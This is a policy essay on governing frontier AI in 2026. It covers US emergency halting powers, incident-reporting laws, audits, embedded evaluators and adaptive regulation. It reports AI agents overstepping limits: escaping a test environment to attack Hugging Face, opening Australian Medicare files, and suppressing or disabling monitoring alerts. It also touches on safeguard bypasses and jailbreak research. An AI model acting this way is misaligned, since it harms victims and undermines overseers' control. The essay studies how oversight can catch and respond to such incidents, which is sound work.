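Otherwise, June could have gone much as it did. Courts may not review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before Anthropic could bring a case on other grounds. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order early, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order simply expired, the public might never learn the reasons for it.

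The standard of evidence is harder to pin down. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. By Anthropic's account, the evidence in June fell far short of this. But the bill defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the attack might not come until next year, so a determined secretary could read the standard loosely. According to press accounts, Anthropic's draft requires the danger itself to be imminent.

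The bill also leaves a gap for smaller dangers. It would make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid the procedure by citing a lesser concern, such as foreign spies using a model for ordinary break-ins, and return to export controls. Anthropic's draft seems to prevent this, since it would stop other federal agencies from independently halting a model at all.

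Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. That is a small sum for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May, but people who deliberately break an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

### Should a judge decide first?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would examine the leading laboratories. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relies on Politico, reports that an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To suspend the model, the department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, DC.

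A judge would have been a useful check in June, because someone outside the administration would have asked what the bypass could do. The requirement need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The bigger problem is that few judges know much about software vulnerabilities, and the two sides' experts would disagree. A judge who cannot tell which expert is right will decide by the burden of proof, which this draft places on the government.

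The requirement to prove imminent danger causes more trouble than the judge's involvement. Tests before release show what a model can do, but they rarely show that a particular attack is about to happen. A government could therefore have good evidence that a model would help someone make a virus and still be unable to prove imminent danger. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for tools that would let the government make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

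The FRONTIER Act would introduce a test close to the expected-value test in the earlier invented examples. Its verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if that risk isn't imminent. But a company that failed the test would mainly have to explain what it was doing about the problem. The secretary could still stop the model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

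A middle level of intervention would help. If officials had strong evidence of a dangerous ability but no sign of an attack, they could require better filters or restrict access to vetted users for a fixed period. These measures would need less proof than a complete suspension. The European Commission already has such a power.

### Bills before Congress

None of this is law in the United States. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft in June, then split it into separate bills so that each would go through fewer committees. Many of the bills passed the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December on a combined bill.

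Two other House proposals concern control over systems that are already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute develop methods for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would make it easier to obey an order like the one in June, but neither bill specifies when the government may give such an order.

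Senate negotiators have discussed making companies show that they take reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). Their draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty to take precautions would shift some of the burden of proof to developers, which neither the June controls nor Anthropic's draft does.

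Any of these bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, have promised to act quickly, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers still disagree about whether it should replace state laws, and Trump opposes anything that could hold the industry back. Agreement on catastrophic risk may be possible. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Republican Ted Cruz, who has chaired the Senate's commerce committee, said he hopes the parties can find common ground on it.

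### Licensing without a licence

Critics call the current American practice secret de facto licensing. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but when Lutnick announced Fable's return, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. OpenAI also waited for clearance. After seeing a competitor lose its best product for 19 days, a company is unlikely to regard the next government request as entirely voluntary.

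An official licence would in some ways be easier for developers. They would know the standard in advance, and the agency would have to meet a deadline and give reasons that a court could examine. Anthropic makes a similar point in its statement of 12 June, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

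Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out other motives. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing in Bove's account shows that the June order continued that dispute, and officials restored access quickly. But Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, and the possibility of another shutdown obviously threatened its value. A company in that position may give way on unrelated matters to stay on good terms with the administration. Publishing its reasons would also protect the government, because it could show that it had acted on evidence about the model.

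### The case for acting first

The national-security argument is that a hearing would take too long. Once people know how to get round a model's safeguards, they can use the method the same day, and attackers are hard to spot among the hundreds of millions of people using a hosted model. Officials may also have intelligence about who plans to use the method, which they cannot disclose without revealing how they got it. Export controls let officials act within hours.

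This is a good reason to let officials act before they explain themselves, but it doesn't justify omitting the explanation. If officials can share a demonstration of a bypass with the developer, they can usually write down what concerns them, and a judge with security clearance can read evidence that the public cannot. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow this principle, since the secretary can act immediately but has to defend the decision later.

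A second argument for speed concerns releases. The executive order aims to get the best American technology into use quickly, and a long review would keep a strong hacking model from hospitals and banks that could use it to defend themselves, as well as from criminals. That was one reason to send Mythos 5 back to selected organisations before Fable returned to the public. It also suggests that a government should count the delay to defenders as a harm when it decides how long a review may last.

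### Who writes the rules?

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would apply to itself, and it is working with some of the largest technology companies on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. It hopes the scale will become a basis for industry-wide rules. Its staff know far more about bypasses than most officials do, so their involvement is useful. But a developer benefits if the scale rates most bypasses as minor, and the June dispute was about whether a bypass was minor.

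More than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, signed a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They asked the government, instead of AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. Anthropic's draft partly meets the request for audits but not the one on states' rights, because it would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would also override these rules.

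Almost no start-up would be large enough to face the FRONTIER Act's audits, so the usual complaint that large companies want rules only they can afford applies less well to it. The audits cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Full independent verification applies only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The Act's emergency power does cover smaller developers if they train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but it would cost them nothing until the government used it.

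The incumbents could gain influence over the verifiers. Under Anthropic's draft, companies would pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to please the company. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to hold a licence that the government can withdraw, but it protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. A merely careless verifier would therefore risk little beyond its licence, although Fathom praises the bill for making verifiers answerable for real-world outcomes.

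### Do state testers have the skill and staff?

Each of these arrangements needs someone who can tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. In the United States, this is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, and the NSA. CAISI has shown that it can find flaws developers miss. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had combined two flaws in ChatGPT agent to take control of a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one working day.

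That was a success for a small expert team working closely with a company, but it is weaker evidence about whether the government could review every frontier model on a deadline. If six developers each released four such models a year and each review took the full 30 days, an average of two reviews would be running at once. Two teams might manage that if the releases were evenly spaced, but companies tend to respond to one another's launches within weeks. Officials would then have to either review models less thoroughly or make some companies wait.

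The executive order also divides expertise awkwardly. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, while the standards institute has only a consulting role. This makes sense for hacking, which the NSA understands very well, but the order gives nobody the same responsibility for biological risks or for models that evade human control. AP quotes Nat Purser, of a group that supports mandatory audits, as saying that models are getting harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

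Private verifiers could relieve the shortage, which is one attraction of the FRONTIER Act. The government would still need people able to judge the verifiers' work and to defend an emergency order at a hearing. If it hired too few, it would end up accepting whatever the verifiers or developers told it.

Britain's AISI has a strong technical team, but like CAISI it depends on companies' willingness to give it access. The US government has reportedly asked developers to give American testers new models before the British institute. The request is understandable, because a government that learns of a new hacking ability first can start repairing its own systems. But if American officials use their full 30 days and the developer wants to launch right after, the British testers might get the model only days before the public does.

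The US and British governments both tested Fable's safeguards before its launch, and neither found a universal jailbreak. Two teams with different methods are more likely to find a weakness than one, and each can check the other if one is under political pressure. The governments could keep this advantage by testing at the same time and comparing results before the launch. If Washington insists on testing first, it should at least share its findings, so that the British team can spend its few remaining days testing something else.

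## How does evidence reach decision-makers after release?

Officials who get a model only days before its launch have to learn most of what matters about it afterwards. Someone at the company, or someone the model has harmed, must notice a problem and report it. Someone else must then check the report and pass it to a person with the authority to act. In 2026, evidence about AI models was held up at each of these steps.

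### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction. On 18 June 2026, one of them accessed non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The second break-in was much larger. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI and outside investigators published longer reports on 26 August.

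| | Break-in | OpenAI knew its agents had done it | OpenAI told others | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | 18 June | August, 44 to 74 days later | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 7 days after the attack ended | The public, 21 July | 8 days |

In both cases, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, though the exact share for the Medicare files depends on the day in August. Once it knew, OpenAI took one day to publicly disclose the Hugging Face case but 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare files.

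The difference in detection is probably largely due to how visible the break-ins were. A software company is likely to notice 700 agents attacking it for two and a half days, while a single agent that opens some files may leave only a few lines in a log. Detection may also get harder. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

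Victims can be the first to notice an attack, as Hugging Face was, but they may not know whose model was responsible. The developer may see strange activity in its logs and be unable to tell whom it affected. An agency that received reports from both could match them. If Hugging Face had told such an agency on 16 July, officials could have asked the few companies with agents of this kind to check their logs that day, and OpenAI might have found the cause up to four days earlier.

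### What companies have to report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a dangerous incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. Most laws cover much less. The table compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
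| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Broadly the same events | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
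| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The American triggers are narrow because a "catastrophic risk" means something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, lists the same three sources of such a risk for California and New York: a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, one that commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and one that evades human control. An agent that breaks into a company and reads its data fits the second, but the damage would normally be far below the threshold.

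Neither of the summer's break-ins is known to have injured anyone. The clause on deceptive models might have covered the Hugging Face attack, but a company's lawyers could easily have argued that it didn't. California's governor seems to have had the same doubt. His executive order of 18 September asked for proposals to extend the definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

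If the laws had covered that attack, and had all been in force, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its deadline would have been 25 July, though it is less clear that the EU rules cover unreleased experimental models. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before all three dates.

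A shorter deadline would have helped more in the Medicare case, but only with the second part of the delay, because the period starts when the company discovers the incident. An expert panel advising California has recommended cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If OpenAI had met that deadline, the Australian government could have known about the incident after 46 to 76 days instead of 84.

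### What SB 53 produced in its first year

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork for SB 53. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies disclose their evidence and decide how to manage their risks, while government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information that later policies can use.

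Most of that information goes to the state and stays there.

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | Everyone |
| A report on each new model before its release | Everyone |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES staff who need to know |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Cal OES, which may share them with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government |
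| Anonymised annual summary of incidents | Everyone, from 2027 |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot know how many incidents, if any, companies reported in 2026 until Cal OES publishes its first summary. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that a developer may also submit its summaries of internal risk on another reasonable schedule instead of quarterly.

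The documents that developers publish under California's SB 53 are hard to check. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law yields a "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

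The main enforcement action of the first year partly supports this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua reports that the case rests on a general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, both older than SB 53.

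No court has tested these claims yet, and the two numbers may refer to different things. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to its published technical reports. But if the complaint is right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents, and the full figure came out because investigators had the power to demand it.

The Carnegie report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation. It treats several basic choices as still open, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate that companies, regulators and their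 critics all recruit from the same small pool of experts, though they don't discredit the report.

### Audits

An audit could answer some questions that a company's own reports leave open. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. Yearly audits work well for checking practices that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its own framework or keeps proper records of incidents. They are less useful for assessing individual models, because a company that releases one every few months could launch several between audits.

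In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for the audits, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors with standards for their independence. The expert panel now recommends requiring independent testing at every stage from training to use.

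Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licence of any auditor that loses its independence or lacks the necessary skill. Companies would still pay the auditors but could not drop one that upset them. However, auditors would then have a reason to please the state, which could use its control over licences and assignments to punish an auditor whose findings embarrassed it.

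### Six METR researchers inside Anthropic

Some risks appear long before an auditor would normally see a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The danger also depended on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider who tests only the model does not see. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

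Anthropic announced the first detailed arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. For the same reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

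Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1, used by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

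Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly that a removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval. The arrangement also gives METR much more access to Anthropic than it had before. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of a risk report, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's staff had to know what to ask for that review, whereas a team working inside the company can come across things it would not have thought to ask about.

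If a redaction were disputed, the public still couldn't tell who was right, because nobody outside the company could see the missing text. California's panel sensibly proposes that licensed verifiers give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The company could then protect its secrets from competitors without hiding them from the government.

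Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR took no payment from developers for its earlier evaluations, though they gave it free use of their models. A permanent team costs far more than an occasional test, so the source of its funding matters more.

Six people can also read only a fraction of what a large company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up. He adds that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, since large banks get whole teams of them. Krell is right that six people cannot vouch for the whole company, but they could still do useful work if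 they chose a few documents at random each month, since staff would not know in advance which ones an outsider would read.

OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, but it appears not to have published comparable terms. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that both choose their own evaluators. A company that chooses its evaluators can usually end the arrangement, and would be most tempted to do so when they find something serious. The law Amodei proposes could remove that choice.

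### Whistleblowers and outside researchers

Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on it.

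These protections may not cover an engineer outside the safety team, who might well be the one to find an odd entry in a log. The panel recommends extending the protections to contractors and former employees. Former employees matter because people often speak only after they leave. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Anyone may express an opinion like that about the whole field, but a former employee who wanted to report a particular concealed incident would have to consider confidentiality agreements and the risk of a lawsuit.

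Outside researchers have less information and even less protection. Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to break them, which companies' terms of use tend to forbid. Researchers who try can lose their accounts or, in the worst case, face legal action. A safe harbour, promised by the company or set in law, would protect researchers who follow certain rules from both.

Suppose a researcher finds that a particular wording gets a chatbot to help with break-ins. Under a typical safe harbour, she would stop testing once she had shown that the wording worked, leave other people's data alone, and report the flaw to the company. She could publish after the company had fixed the flaw or after a set period, perhaps 90 days. Without a safe harbour, a cautious researcher may not test the model, and the company may first learn of the wording when an attacker uses it.

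Companies fear that criminals would claim to be researchers. The safe harbour's conditions largely deal with this, because anyone who used a flaw to rob a bank would have broken them. A company could also ask researchers to register first, though it should not be able to turn away its critics. A safe harbour would not have revealed either of the summer's break-ins, since outside researchers cannot see what a company's agents do during internal tests. It is most useful for flaws in models that the public can already use.

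### Does reporting punish the companies that look hardest?

A company that monitors its agents carefully will find more incidents and have more to report. OpenAI published its finding that agents had disabled monitoring, along with research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise, and Bonta cited both in his lawsuit. This gives OpenAI's competitors a reason to be less open. Voluntary reporting was already uncommon before the lawsuit. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford study regularly carried out incident reports.

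The fines in SB 53 are too small to outweigh the incentive to hide an incident. The maximum is $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). If a company thinks a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming to light, its expected fine is at most $100,000, which is negligible for a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators matter partly because they make discovery more likely.

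Raw incident counts can also make the less safe company look safer. In an invented example, company A runs its agents a million times and reports 80 incidents, while company B runs its agents 250,000 times and reports 10. A's monitoring catches 80% of incidents, so about 100 really happened, or one in every 10,000 runs. B's monitoring catches only 5%, so about 200 happened, or eight in every 10,000 runs, which is eight times A's rate.

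Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such incidents because they push a model to keep probing its surroundings and work around obstacles, and because companies run them many thousands of times. A developer that tests thoroughly for hacking will therefore look worse than one that hardly tests for it.

A regulator can correct for both problems by asking for more than a count of incidents. Each report could state how many times the company ran its agents and on what kind of task. The regulator could also record how often the victim noticed an incident before the developer did, as happened with Hugging Face. To estimate how many incidents the company misses, an embedded evaluator could stage harmless escapes without warning the monitoring team. If the team notices 40 out of 50, it is probably catching about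 80% of similar incidents. Staged escapes may be easier to spot than real ones, since the evaluator can only stage what it has thought of, but even a rough estimate gives the company less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

Aviation deals with the fear of punishment more directly. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them. NASA removes the names and warns the industry about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The programme excludes accidents and crimes, and operators must report accidents to investigators separately.

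An AI regulator could copy this division. Companies would have to report actual harm, and they would be protected from fines for near misses they reported promptly. Hiding a near miss would carry a much larger penalty than SB 53 allows. The protection should not stop victims from suing, and it should lapse if the same failure recurred because the company had not fixed it.

Aviation's confidentiality is harder to copy. Only a few companies could have lost control of 700 advanced agents, so readers would immediately guess which one did, whereas thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake. California also keeps the collection of reports less separate from enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can share the incident reports. NASA, which collects pilots' reports, cannot fine them.

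Attackers could also learn from detailed reports how to repeat an incident. This risk explains why SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, and it is a good reason to keep the method secret until developers and victims have fixed the weakness. It doesn't justify withholding the number of incidents, how long each went unnoticed, or whether the company has dealt with the cause. An annual summary could reach other developers a year after the event, but they need a warning much sooner, and a confidential alert could go out within days.

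### From a report to a decision

The people who receive the evidence also need the power to act on it. Cal OES collects incident reports but cannot order a company to shut down a model. The attorney general can sue, but lawsuits are slow. Newsom issued his executive order 67 days after the Hugging Face attack ended, and Bonta filed his lawsuit after 126 days. OpenAI could act much faster, and says it responded by tightening its limits on internet access and adding monitoring, but this left the decision with the company that had failed to prevent the attack.

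California's panel wants state officials to have emergency power to halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. After each order, Cal OES would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance. The proposal is not binding, and state legislators can't introduce bills again until 7 December.

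Under these standards, the Medicare break-in would probably not have justified a shutdown. The Australian government needed to know which files the agent had reached. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, it would not have ensured this, because foreign governments are not among the bodies it lets California share reports with. California officials could have told the US federal government, which would then have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

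## How can rules be written so that they change as evidence arrives?

SB 53 does not provide for warning another country that an AI agent has opened that country's files, probably because nobody drafting the law expected an agent to do that. Legislators can amend any law, but they tend to do it after a public failure, when they have little time to study what went wrong. The alternative is to write rules that require study and revision from the start.

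*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) defines planned adaptation as an advance commitment by officials to re-examine a rule from scratch, combined with a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-examination. A rule that a minister may change at any time is flexible, but the minister has no duty to re-examine it or find out whether it works, and can change it for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. In practice, a planned adaptation rule has to specify what evidence officials will collect, when it will be reviewed, who will review it and who will pay.

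### Five programmes out of 32

Every US president from Carter to Clinton told federal agencies to review their existing rules. To look for the results, McCray and colleagues assembled 32 federal initiatives, most of them in environment, health and safety, that supposedly revised old rules. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or had changed anything of substance. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

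Some of the remaining agencies had either changed rules without studying their effects or studied the effects and left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the reports to adjust a rule. Only five programmes had both studied the effects of their rules and changed the rules: those for air quality, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

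The search was informal, so it may have missed some programmes. But people had put forward all 32 initiatives as examples of rule revision, so planned adaptation is probably much rarer among rules in general than five in 32 suggests.

The air quality programme is the most developed. Every five years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is supposed to review its limits on six common pollutants. Its research staff summarise what scientists know about a pollutant's health effects, and an outside committee checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to change the limit only after these steps. For airborne particles, Congress also gave the EPA much more research money than it had asked for, and the National Academies helped focus a ten-year research programme on the questions that the coming reviews would have to answer.

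The EPA's first particle standard covered all airborne particles, but studies showed that the smaller ones were most strongly associated with illness. The EPA therefore moved to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. It has tightened some limits and relaxed others across the six pollutants. It has also regularly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued.

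Regular reviews can lapse when their funding ends, as happened in the nutrition programmes. A panel of scientists used to update the recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals about every five years. It lost its core funding in 1995, and since then it has reviewed a nutrient only when there were enough sponsors. Its 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies.

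In aviation, accidents prompt safety reviews, so the reviews don't follow a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident, and each accident can lead to a recommendation. An AI regulator could use incident reports in the same way if it had investigators to send.

### Five devices, and how they fail

| Device | How it works | How it tends to fail |
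|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An agency must re-examine the rule by a set date | The agency misses the date, or nobody acts on its findings |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless legislators renew it | A deadlock ends a useful rule, or legislators renew it without looking |
| Delegated power | An agency may change a number in the rule without a new law | The agency never uses the power, or uses it for whoever lobbies hardest |
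| Automatic trigger | A measured event brings in a stricter or looser rule | The measure is wrong, noisy or easy to manipulate |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms try a product on a few customers, under supervision and relaxed rules | The trial attracts investors but teaches the regulator little |

An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the rule. This is reasonable for an emergency measure, such as the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act, but risky for a permanent safeguard. If a divided legislature has an 80% chance of agreeing on each renewal, regardless of the evidence, the rule has only a 51% chance of surviving three renewals.

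Automatic triggers avoid that kind of deadlock. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies decide beforehand which capabilities, incident patterns or signs of misuse will trigger tighter access controls, independent review or suspension. He has not tested the scheme, and triggers based on incidents have a statistical problem when incidents are rare.

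Suppose a regulator tightens its rules whenever three or more serious incidents occur in one quarter. If the normal rate is one a quarter and incidents happen independently, chance alone will produce three or more in 8% of quarters, so there will be at least one false alarm in about 28% of years. If the true rate doubles to two a quarter, the trigger will miss the change in 68% of quarters. These errors do much less harm when the trigger opens an investigation than when it shuts down a product.

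### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act relies mainly on delegating power to the European Commission to update its rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change this threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months.

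The threshold needs to change because training methods improve and the largest training runs grow. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third, while the largest runs grow fourfold. A model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026, so developers could reproduce its abilities well below the threshold. But if the largest run in 2024 used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the largest in 2026 would use sixteen times as many. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching the same abilities, but raise it to keep covering only the leading developers. The choice depends on what the threshold is for, so evidence about computing trends cannot settle it.

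Any such number is also an incomplete measure. Xavier points out that developers now add much of a model's ability after the main training run, or by letting it reason for longer when it is used. Paz adds that firms may split a system into parts or relabel it to avoid a threshold.

The Act deals with this through a panel of independent scientists, which can alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level or has abilities comparable to those of the largest models. The Commission can then designate the model even if it falls below the threshold. This division of labour is sensible because the threshold is easy to apply to every model and the panel can look closely at a few.

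The table compares the threshold with the air quality standards and with the definitions in SB 53.

| | US air quality standards | EU compute threshold | SB 53's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Effects of each pollutant on health | Improvements in algorithms and hardware | Technical developments, research and international standards |
| Date | Every five years | "When necessary" | By 1 January 2027, then every year |
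| Reviewer | EPA research staff, checked by outside scientists | The Commission | California's Department of Technology |
| Who can change the rule | The head of the EPA | The Commission, subject to objections | The state legislature |
| Money for new research | A ten-year programme on particles | None set aside in the Act | None set aside in the law |

The Commission has the power to act quickly, but it has no deadline for considering whether to act, apart from a general review of the Act due in 2029. It could fix this by publishing a short statement each year on whether the threshold is still appropriate, giving its reasons even when it leaves the number unchanged.

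California, by contrast, has set a date for its review, but the department can only make recommendations, which the legislature may ignore. The review also covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not which incidents they must report. The summer's break-ins exposed a weakness in the reporting rules, and work on it began only after an order from the governor. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, predicts that California's early choices will shape how it manages risk for years, so a faulty definition could last a long time.

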